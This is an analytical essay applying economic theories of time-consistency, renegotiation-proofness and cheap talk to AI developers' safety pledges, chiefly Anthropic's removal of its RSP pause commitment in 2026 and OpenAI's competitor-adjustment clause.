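Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, studied how someone should plan if he knows that he will later want something else, a problem the economists Robert Strotz and Robert Pollak had studied earlier. Asheim argued that subgame-perfection is too weak for this purpose, and showed that one general concept covers both consistent planning by one person and renegotiation-proofness among several.

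*Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) studies a dynasty, a succession of decision-makers. Ales and Sleet call a plan revision-proof if it withstands changes that several decision-makers make jointly. This rules out any path that the decision-makers can sustain only by threatening to revert to something worse than an available alternative. But in an important class of games, a careful choice of what happens after a departure from the plan makes many of the subgame-perfect paths revision-proof, and in some cases all of them. The halving plan in the example above works in a similar way.

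Comparing *v* with *K* takes the revision cost as given. Ales and Sleet's definition also requires that the later players would go through with the behaviour that creates the cost.

Neither the halving plan nor the simple comparison explains how a developer first gains people's trust. *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2018) extends Kocherlakota's approach to situations in which past choices change what is available later. Its first example is a household that always gives extra weight to the present, so it would like to start saving properly next year. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.4, the household values each further period a tenth less than the last, and it also halves the weight of everything after the present. By the paper's formulas, a household that cannot bind its later selves saves 22% of its income in every period, while one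 that could bind them would save 22% now and make them save 36%.

Bassetto and colleagues allow only plans that meet two conditions. First, no later decision-maker may prefer an earlier one's position, which rules out saving 22% now and 36% later. Second, the first decision-maker must not gain by saving at her own preferred rate and leaving the next one to start the plan. With the numbers above, the best such plan can start no higher than about 27%, and the saving rate then rises slowly towards 34%. If the plan started at 34%, the first decision-maker would save 22% and let her successor start it. Bassetto and colleagues interpret this as an account of how institutions gradually build goodwill.

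Early safety frameworks resemble a household's plan that commits its future selves to saving. They required little of the people who wrote them and a great deal of whoever would be in charge when a dangerous model existed. If the comparison holds, a developer with no record of keeping pledges would be more believable starting with modest sacrifices and increasing them as it kept its pledges.

These tests do not always give an answer. In *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, Frug and Gavan (2025) describe the general idea as sorting plans into a Good set and a Bad set. A Good plan leads only to Good plans, and the players never want to leave it for another Good one. From a Bad plan, they will at some point agree to switch to a Good one. Frug and Gavan construct a game in which this sorting is possible for any fixed number of periods but not when the game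 has no last period. Since safety frameworks have no end date, the theory may be unable to classify some pledges, although the game is quite special.

Asheim's work gives some support to people who call a unilateral revision a renegotiation, because it puts a planner's successive selves in the same framework as the parties to a contract. The comparison is limited, though, because both parties to a contract are present when they renegotiate it, while nobody is left to refuse on behalf of the earlier plan when a developer revises a pledge. The people who made the pledge have already made their decision, and even those who still work there now face the gains and losses of the later date.

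### Who the public is and how much it would lose

The comparison of *v*, *u* and *K* also treated the public as one party with one loss, but whether a public with a veto would agree to a revision depends on who holds the veto. The public includes the developer's customers, who may want the new model, and people who would be exposed to its dangers without using it. Suppose customers gain 40 from ending a pause and the people exposed lose 45, so that the public as a whole loses 5. A negotiator for the whole public would accept the developer's offer, but one for the people exposed would refuse it, since the developer can pay them at most 30.

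Large groups also cannot bargain as an employer and a worker can. A loss of 50 spread over fifty million people gives each of them almost no reason to act. Matsuyama (1997), in *Credibility and Intertemporal Consistency*, met a version of this problem when he applied two tests of renegotiation-proofness, both designed for two-person games, to a government that faces many small private agents. He used that setting to examine the tests' strengths and weaknesses.

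People also disagree about the size of *u*. A developer can argue that its pause protects almost nobody, because rivals will build the same model anyway. Rost argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow, so dropping a pledge harms the public partly through what other companies then do. Suppose the loss is 5 if rivals would carry on regardless and 50 if the pledge was restraining them. With *v* = 30, the public should refuse the change if it thinks the chance that the pledge restrains rivals is above 56%. Reasonable people could easily estimate that chance as higher or lower than 56%.

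A counterparty with a veto can refuse any offer that falls below its own estimate of what it would lose, without settling this argument. It might also exaggerate its loss to get a better offer, which would block some worthwhile changes. Without a veto, only the developer's estimate of *u* affects the decision, and the developer has 30 to gain by making that estimate small.

The developer's estimate matters only if the developer cares about the public, as many people who work at these companies do. Suppose it counts each unit of the public's loss as 0.4 of a unit of its own. It then drops the pledge only if *v* exceeds *K* + 0.4*u*. If it believes *u* is 50, the threshold is 32 and it keeps the pause. If it believes *u* is 5, the threshold is 14 and it ends the pause. A well-meaning developer's decision therefore depends on its forecast about its competitors, which it makes when a pause has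 become expensive.

Rost objects to unilateral change regardless of the size of the loss. He cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its RSP, which outside observers described as weakening several commitments. He writes that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, and that Anthropic did not consult the people affected. Rost uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, an uncontrolled power to interfere in other people's lives. On this view, people have reason to object to the developer's power over them even if the developer uses it well. The comparison of *v* and *u* leaves out this objection because it covers only outcomes.

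### Pledges that reserve the right to amend

Developers can reply that they never promised to keep the rules fixed. Read strictly, a framework with an amendment procedure commits the developer to pause under certain conditions unless it first changes the policy. On this reading, a developer that changes the policy through that procedure has done what it said it would do, and the public has lost nothing it was entitled to expect.

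This reading is fair to the text, but it makes the pledge worth less. People who notice the reserved right will feel less let down when the developer uses it, so the revision cost falls. If that cost falls from 12 to 6 in the earlier example, the developer keeps the pledge one time in ten instead of one in five. A developer can have both the benefit of a firm-sounding promise and the freedom to amend it only if its audience overlooks the amendment clause.

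A reserved right to revise a pledge can be much narrower than the power to rewrite all of it. Rost describes how the US medical regulator, the FDA, handles devices whose software changes after approval. The manufacturer specifies in advance which changes are acceptable and which would trigger a new review. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets any party withdraw, as North Korea did in 2003, but only after 90 days' notice.

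A notice period can make *u* smaller by giving others time to prepare, though it does not give anyone a veto. If 90 days allowed officials and other companies to take precautions that cut the public's loss from 50 to 25, the developer could end its pause and compensate everyone out of its gain of 30. A short delay also helped the parties in Rubinstein and Wolinsky's contracts, but neither party could cancel it, whereas a developer can delete a notice period from its own framework.

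### Pledges as statements of intention

A developer might go further and say that its framework was never a commitment, only an honest statement of what the company intended at the time, and that the company also told people when its intentions changed. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the pledge was revision-proof, because it never bound the company to anything.

Statements of intention can be useful even when nothing enforces them, provided the speaker and the listener want fairly similar things. Frug and Gavan's paper studies such communication, which economists call cheap talk because the speaker can say anything without a direct penalty. Their example can easily be applied to a developer that reports a model's safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, to an official who decides how much freedom to allow it. The official wants the freedom to match the safety, and the developer always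 wants 0.125 more. If the developer knows the exact figure and the two talk once, the most it can credibly report is whether the model is above or below 0.25.

Now suppose the developer learns in stages. It first finds out whether the figure is above or below 0.4, and later the exact number. Both sides would like it to report the first finding honestly and then say nothing more. But if it reports "above 0.4", both will want to talk again when it knows more, and it could then credibly say whether the figure is above or below 0.45. This gives the developer a reason to lie in its first report when the figure is below 0.4. It then expects an average of 0.2 and would like the official to allow 0.325. An honest report gets it 0.2. If it lies and later claims the figure is between 0.4 and 0.45, it gets 0.425, which is closer to what it wants. The official therefore cannot believe the first report.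 The only revision-proof outcome is for the developer to wait until it knows the exact figure and then report whether it is above or below 0.25, which tells the official less than an honest first report would.

So the problem of revision remains even if we call a pledge information. In the example, the early report would have been credible if the two sides could have committed not to reopen the conversation, even though both would want to.

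A revision cost can also make a statement of intention more informative by discouraging developers that do not mean it. Suppose one developer expects a pause to cost it between 0 and 20, another expects between 0 and 60, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. With *K* = 12, the pledge costs the first developer 8.4 on average and the second 10.8. If making the pledge brings goodwill worth 10, only the first developer makes it, so outsiders can identify it and infer that it will pause three times in five. If *K* were 4, the pledge would cost either developer less than 4 on average, both would make it, and it would not help outsiders tell them apart.

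When a developer drops a pledge, an outsider who knows that the revision cost was 12 also learns that the developer valued its freedom at more than 12. If the developer was the second of the two, its average gain in the cases where it drops the pledge is 36, three times the revision cost. The outsider can use that figure when the same developer publishes its next version.

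## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It left the promise in place through three revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and removed it in the fourth, in February 2026. In November 2026 it delayed a training run and held back new models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented these steps as voluntary.

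### The wording from version 1.0 to version 3.4

In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models or to delay deployment whenever its safeguards lagged. The table gives the key wording of the versions that followed, using Anthropic's later summary for the first. The RSP requires the board of directors to approve each change after consulting the LTBT.

| Version | In force from | Anthropic's words | Effect on the pause |
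|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | In a 2025 summary, a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Pause or delay whenever safeguards lag |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards | Same promise, different triggers |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | A specific pause with a stated end |
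| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about its recommendations for the industry | General promise removed |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | "we remain free to take measures such as pausing" | Pausing allowed but not required |

Version 2.0 kept Anthropic's pause commitment but changed what would trigger it. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards, but under version 2.0 the same ability would only prompt more testing. Anthropic had concluded that this ability did not call for ASL-3 protections at the level it first had in mind.

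Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. The pause in training comparable models would also apply. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, but it promised to warn staff that pauses could happen. Outsiders could read in advance what would start and end a pause, but Anthropic's own executives would judge whether those conditions had been met.

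After Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the promise could require a pause only at higher thresholds. Anthropic had left the safeguards for those thresholds largely undefined, but had said it would describe them before it trained or deployed any model that reached one. One of these thresholds was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress by AI itself. At that threshold, Anthropic required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries. By early 2026, the promise mostly meant that Anthropic would build defences against such adversaries before it trained a model that reached this threshold.

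On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had not reached a lower threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would not have required a pause. It required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed its pause commitment. The commitment did not require a pause at the time, but the company could foresee its models reaching the higher thresholds.

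Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, and moves security against hostile states to the recommendations. For AI that greatly speeds up research, Anthropic's own plans consist of experimental security projects, central logs of all critical development work, regular checks on how its models behave, better internal testing of its safeguards, and reports reviewed by at least one outside party. The company broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but writes that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. It kept some narrower commitments to delay its work in situations that depend on what its rivals do.

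Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company said this clarified what was already true under version 3.0. That is right, since a company needs no policy to be free to pause. The sentence created no commitment, but it made clear to staff and investors that a pause would not conflict with the policy.

Anthropic's notes on versions 3.2 and 3.3 list no change to this position. Version 3.2 concerned the trustees' powers, and version 3.3 mainly concerned the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the section of recommendations for the industry.

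### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

Anthropic argues that the total risk from all AI developers is what matters to society, and that this total may hardly fall if one developer stops and the rest continue. By its account, the earlier RSP committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not others did the same.

Anthropic also makes the stronger claim that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The claim is therefore a forecast that depends largely on how rivals would respond to a pause.

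Anthropic's history gives some reason to think rivals respond to what it does. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic credited the RSP with encouraging the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers, and calls these effects very strong. If rivals copy Anthropic's commitments, some may also copy their removal.

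Anthropic could reply that rivals copy practices that are easy to adopt, and that a long halt is not easy. A competitor loses little by publishing a framework but might gain a lot by training while Anthropic pauses. Amodei also argues that a company has more influence when it leads, though he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that does not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responds to that footnote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He points out that a company in second place can still raise others' standards, so a pause that lost Anthropic its lead would weaken its influence without ending it. He also thinks the standard Anthropic sets is far too low, so racing ahead to set it is not worthwhile.

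Anthropic also argues that it was harder than expected to judge whether its models had crossed its thresholds. In biology, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that they pose little risk. But these results do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end.

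Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was well below it, and Anthropic says it took this precautionary approach. But the ambiguity about whether models had crossed thresholds damaged the hope that a clear crossing would persuade governments and other companies to act.

Ambiguous test results do make a promise to pause more burdensome, because the developer may halt for a harmless model. In the earlier case, a developer gains *v* = 30 by dropping its pause, and the public loses *u* = 50 if the model is dangerous. If an ambiguous result means a one-in-four chance of danger, and the public loses nothing when the model is harmless, its expected loss is 12.5. A public with a veto would then agree to end the pause in exchange for compensation. If the chance of danger were above three in five, it would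 refuse, because its expected loss would exceed the developer's gain.

The company had also hoped for help from governments. It had expected that its strictest safeguards would be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that by the time it needed them the world would see the danger and coordinate. California, New York and the EU did begin to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic found that US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had made little progress on safety. A developer that needs government help to keep a promise can make the promise conditional on that help.

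To show how hard the safeguards had become, Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting model weights. RAND judged its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". Yet for AI that greatly accelerates research, version 3.0 recommends security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. The RAND quotation is therefore better evidence of difficulty at the furthest thresholds than at the next one.

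A company can keep a promise to pause until a safeguard exists, even if the safeguard is impossible, by staying paused. The pause might then have no end in sight. Anthropic's real objection is therefore to the harm an indefinite pause would do to the company and, by its account, to everyone else.

Anthropic considered the easier option of keeping the pause commitment but defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the RSP. The choice deserves some credit, since outsiders can spot a deleted promise far more easily than an undemanding standard.

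### Would the public have agreed?

Anthropic is in effect claiming that *u*, the public's loss from dropping the pledge, is small or even negative. If pausing alone makes the world less safe, people outside the company are better off without the pledge and would have agreed to drop it without asking for anything in return.

Suppose the public loses 50 from the revision if the pledge was holding rivals back, but gains 10 if rivals would have continued anyway, because a careful developer then stays at the frontier. Anthropic gains 30 either way.

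| Chance that the pledge restrains rivals | Public's expected loss | What a public with a veto would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −4 | Agree freely |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | Agree for a price between 10 and 30 |
| 3 in 4 | 35 | Refuse |

The public agrees without compensation if the chance is below one in six and refuses whatever compensation is offered if it is above two in three. Someone who finds Anthropic's argument fairly persuasive and puts the chance at one in three should still think the public was owed some compensation.

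When it revised the commitment, Anthropic also pledged to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, set out its safety goals in a public Roadmap, and submit some reports to outside review. A public with a veto might well have asked for measures like these, but Anthropic chose them without bargaining, and it says the Roadmap goals "are not hard commitments". The compensation for the revision therefore consists largely of new pledges that Anthropic can also change unilaterally.

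No body existed that could accept or refuse the revision on behalf of the people most exposed to a dangerous model, so it would be unfair to blame Anthropic for not consulting one. The company's procedure also gives outsiders little chance to object before a change. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not allow any period for comment.

Version 3.0 contains one check on the company's estimate of *u*. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals pose the same danger anyway, it needs the approval of the board and the trustees, as GovAI noted, and it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'. It must also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes its own contribution is small. Outsiders can then see and dispute the reasoning, but only after the decision.

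In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. One is that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's transparency law, its strict filtering of biological questions, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but he suspects that other considerations forced several of them.

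Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic gives weight to the public's loss, but it does not show that the company estimates the loss correctly.

Others think a pause would be valuable even if rivals did not immediately follow. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal to China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so it would probably require international coordination. He therefore agrees with Anthropic that one company, or even one country, cannot do enough alone, but he sees this as a reason to pause early and negotiate rather than, as Anthropic does, a reason to drop the promise to pause.

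### The right to revise and the people who relied on the promise

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who has defended version 3.0, points out that the RSP always included the right to revise it. Version 2.2 supports him, since it makes proposing updates one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties and describes the company's approach to risk as "iterative".

In the same passage of version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it would look for ways to "improve and strengthen" its framework, which suggests a direction for the changes. Someone reading this in 2025 could expect new thresholds, better tests and different security rules, but had little reason to expect the company to withdraw its central promise. Anthropic might answer that version 3.0 is stronger overall because it requires much more disclosure. That depends on how much disclosure is worth compared with a promise to stop, which people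 can reasonably disagree about.

Mowshowitz's charge that people had relied on a promise can be correct even if Karnofsky is also correct. Karnofsky's point shows that Anthropic did not breach its policy by amending it, but people may still have acted on the expectation that the promise would last. Similarly, students will have studied for an exam that their teacher cancels, even if she never said that she could not cancel it.

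Some of the best evidence that people relied on the RSP comes from Anthropic. The company credits the RSP with encouraging other frameworks and says that the principles behind such standards helped inform early legislation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He tells new recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, so by his account Anthropic's reputation for caution also gave it influence over its rivals.

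This evidence concerns the RSP and the company's reputation as a whole. Amodei does not say how many recruits cared about the promise to pause, and some may have joined for Anthropic's research on understanding models or for other reasons. A survey asking employees who joined before February 2026 whether they would have come without that promise would be more informative. Still, the pause would have cost Anthropic more to honour than any other part of the RSP, so it probably did the most to make the rest of the document convincing.

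People who relied on the promise also lost different amounts when Anthropic dropped it. An employee can leave, though that may mean a career move he would not otherwise have made. A rival can revise its own framework in turn. A citizen who opposed regulation because the companies seemed to be restraining themselves cannot recover the time that passed without a law. Anthropic lobbied for some regulation in those years, which makes it less responsible for this last loss than a company that used its pledges to argue against new laws.

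### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Nine months after the revision, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of the thresholds to which the old promise might have applied. In version 3.0, the company had set a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In version 3.1, it clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity.

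Anthropic discussed the threshold in its prospectus that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the safety document assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus described the company's expectations for its future research.

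METR had just examined the same question with access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to the RSP. He accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details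 could help others go faster.

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP. This account comes from Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, and is weaker evidence than the prospectus. Techkoll also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, issued a statement that day condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build its successors. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

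Under version 3.0, a model that meets the threshold triggers the security projects, logs, assessments and reports in Anthropic's own plan, but not a halt. The closest threshold in version 2.2, the dramatic acceleration of AI progress, is not identical, but it carried a stricter requirement of at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic expected future models to meet the new threshold, so if the old promise had still applied, the company would probably have had to define that security standard and comply with it before training them.

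Removing the pause may have made the announcement easier. A company that must stop when it meets a threshold has a strong reason to find that it has not met it yet, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. That reason is much weaker if the company must only write reports and strengthen its monitoring. This explanation fits Anthropic's decision to declare the threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for a model that clearly qualified. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be frank, since METR had published its doubts five days earlier and a company can face legal liability for misleading investors.

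### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company had also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models.

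In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits, and he said he believes companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This statement is much looser than the one in version 2.2. Under it, Anthropic would stop if its leaders lost confidence in the whole enterprise, but no test result or missing safeguard would oblige them to do so.

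The November delay resembles what the old promise required, because Anthropic expected its future models to meet a threshold and put off training the next one while it improved its security. But the old promise specified the security standard that would end a pause, and in November Anthropic instead set the delay to end in January. The announcement doesn't show that Anthropic's defences will withstand a hostile state by then.

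*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new base model for more than a month, and the commentary concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The second objection is stronger, but it also applied to the old promise, under which Anthropic's executives would have judged whether the company had met the ASL-3 standard.

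The pause shows that Anthropic can slow down without a pledge requiring it to, and it was not the first example. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic was therefore delaying one of its most valuable models in the same month that it removed its promise to delay models.

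It is harder to tell from these pauses whether the pledge mattered. The developer described earlier counts each unit of the public's loss as 0.4 of a unit of its own. With *u* = 50 and a revision cost of 12, it keeps a pledged pause if the pause costs at most 32. Without a pledge, it pauses only if the cost is at most 20. The pledge therefore changes its decision only when the cost is between 20 and 32. If it pauses without a pledge, the cost must have been at most 20, so a pledge would have made no difference.

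If each week of delay reduced this developer's payoff by 2, it would accept a pause of up to ten weeks without a pledge and up to sixteen weeks with one. A voluntary delay of six weeks doesn't show whether it would keep pausing through weeks eleven to sixteen. But it suggests that the developer gives real weight to the public's loss, so an outsider who had assumed that it gave none should now think a longer voluntary pause more likely.

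The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it appears. The company had released new versions of its two leading models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% that morning, but notes that a major provider of stock indexes was adding the company that day, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors judged the pause. Amodei, however, described the company's delays as costly.

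Dropping the pledge may have contributed to the pause. Nolan also reported that by November Anthropic faced mounting criticism from people in AI safety whom it had once counted as allies, and a visible delay is one way to respond to them. If the company paused partly to win back trust that it lost in February, the pause would be evidence that dropping the pledge had harmed the company. Amodei's stated reason is that the steps demonstrate Anthropic's belief in the laws he proposes. Anthropic could have had both motives, and the public record does not show whether it did.

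A voluntary pause also gives other people little basis for planning. An official deciding in October whether to prepare for a new model could not have known that Anthropic would hold it back, because the company had not said when it would pause. Under version 2.2, the official could have read which conditions would lead to a pause, and could have called it a breach if Anthropic carried on despite them. Amodei writes that he hopes to formalise the November steps over time. If Anthropic adds the 14-day wait to the RSP, for example, it will still be able to remove it, but outsiders will be able to tell whether the company has broken the rule or changed it.

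## Clauses that loosen a pledge when rivals act

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause largely because its rivals might not pause as well, a reason it could have foreseen in 2023. A developer that foresees a reason to change its pledge can write it into the pledge from the start, as economists generally recommend. Under the renegotiation-proofness principle, parties who know how they will later rewrite a contract can sign the rewritten version at the outset, and anyone who relies on it then knows what to expect. In a safety framework, this means including a contingent clause, such as "we will pause unless a competitor releases a similar model without safeguards".

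### What a condition adds to a promise

The public loses 50 if the developer drops a pause that was holding rivals back, and 5 if rivals were going ahead anyway. The developer gains 30 by dropping the pause and loses only 12 by revising its pledge, so the loss is too small to stop it in either case.

The developer may lose so little by giving up the pause because outsiders cannot tell why it did so. Suppose they would forgive a developer whose rivals had gone ahead, but would withdraw trust worth 40 from one that merely found the pause inconvenient. If they think there is a 30% chance that inconvenience was the only reason, the developer loses 0.3 × 40 = 12.

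Now suppose the pledge has an exception for when a careless rival goes ahead, and anyone can check whether it applies. If a rival has gone ahead, the developer ends its pause and loses no trust, and the public loses 5. If no rival has, everyone knows the developer has no excuse. Ending the pause would then lose it 40 and gain it only 30, so it keeps the pause and the public avoids a loss of 50. The conditional pledge promises less than the absolute one, but the developer keeps it when no rival has gone ahead, which is when the pause protects the public most.

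The result changes if only the developer can tell whether the exception applies. It can then claim that a rival has gone ahead when none has, and it loses the 40 only if someone finds out. The developer gains from a false claim if the chance of discovery is below three in four. The condition therefore has to be verifiable, in the contract-theory sense, or close to it.

### Breaking a rule at a price

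Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) proposes a way to handle good reasons for departing from a rule that nobody could list in advance. In her model, a government wants low inflation but is always tempted to allow a little more to raise employment. It can guard against this temptation by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but such a banker does too little to help when a severe shock hits the economy. Lohmann therefore lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty that it set in advance.

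She found that the best cost of overruling the banker is above zero but finite. In normal times the government would gain too little from doing so to justify the cost, so the banker sets policy freely. In a severe shock the banker gives way just enough to keep the government from stepping in, so the government never uses its power to overrule.

A safety pledge could have a price of this kind. Suppose the developer's gain from dropping a pause is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and the public loses 30 whenever the pause is dropped. If dropping the pause is free, the developer always does it, and its average gain of 30 equals the public's loss. If it can never drop the pause, nobody gains or loses. But if it must pay 30 into a fund that benefits the public, it drops the pause only when it gains more than 30, which happens half the time. Its average gain in those cases is 45, so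 after the fee makes up for the public's loss, the developer keeps 15 on average.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's sets such a fee. The closest either comes is requiring the company to admit publicly that it is relying on an exception, which could lose it some trust.

Lohmann's result is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting a record with no overrides. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, which leadership appoints, is asked to make its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. If leadership never rejects the group's advice, the two may agree, or the group may be recommending only what it expects leadership to accept.

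### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a contingent clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies when another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
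- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, summarises the clause more briefly. It mentions only a rival's release of a high-risk system and omits the duty to share information. The framework's own trigger also covers systems a rival has built but not released, which makes it harder to check because outsiders seldom know about them.

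Under the 2023 beta, OpenAI could release only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing only those it rated "high" or lower. Neither rule depended on what other companies did. OpenAI's 2025 change log lists the new clause in an entry that begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk".

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be current. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

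The framework also lets rivals' conduct influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply its three conditions for lowering requirements to this assessment. The group could therefore judge a model's safeguards sufficient partly because a rival's are worse, and OpenAI might regard its requirements as unchanged. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so an attentive reader might notice, but it may summarise or redact what it publishes.

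### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

Anthropic's version 3.0 has an appendix of commitments that depend on its rivals. The two that can require a delay both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold of two years of AI progress in one year.

One commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so ending it does not require the clear evidence needed to trigger it.

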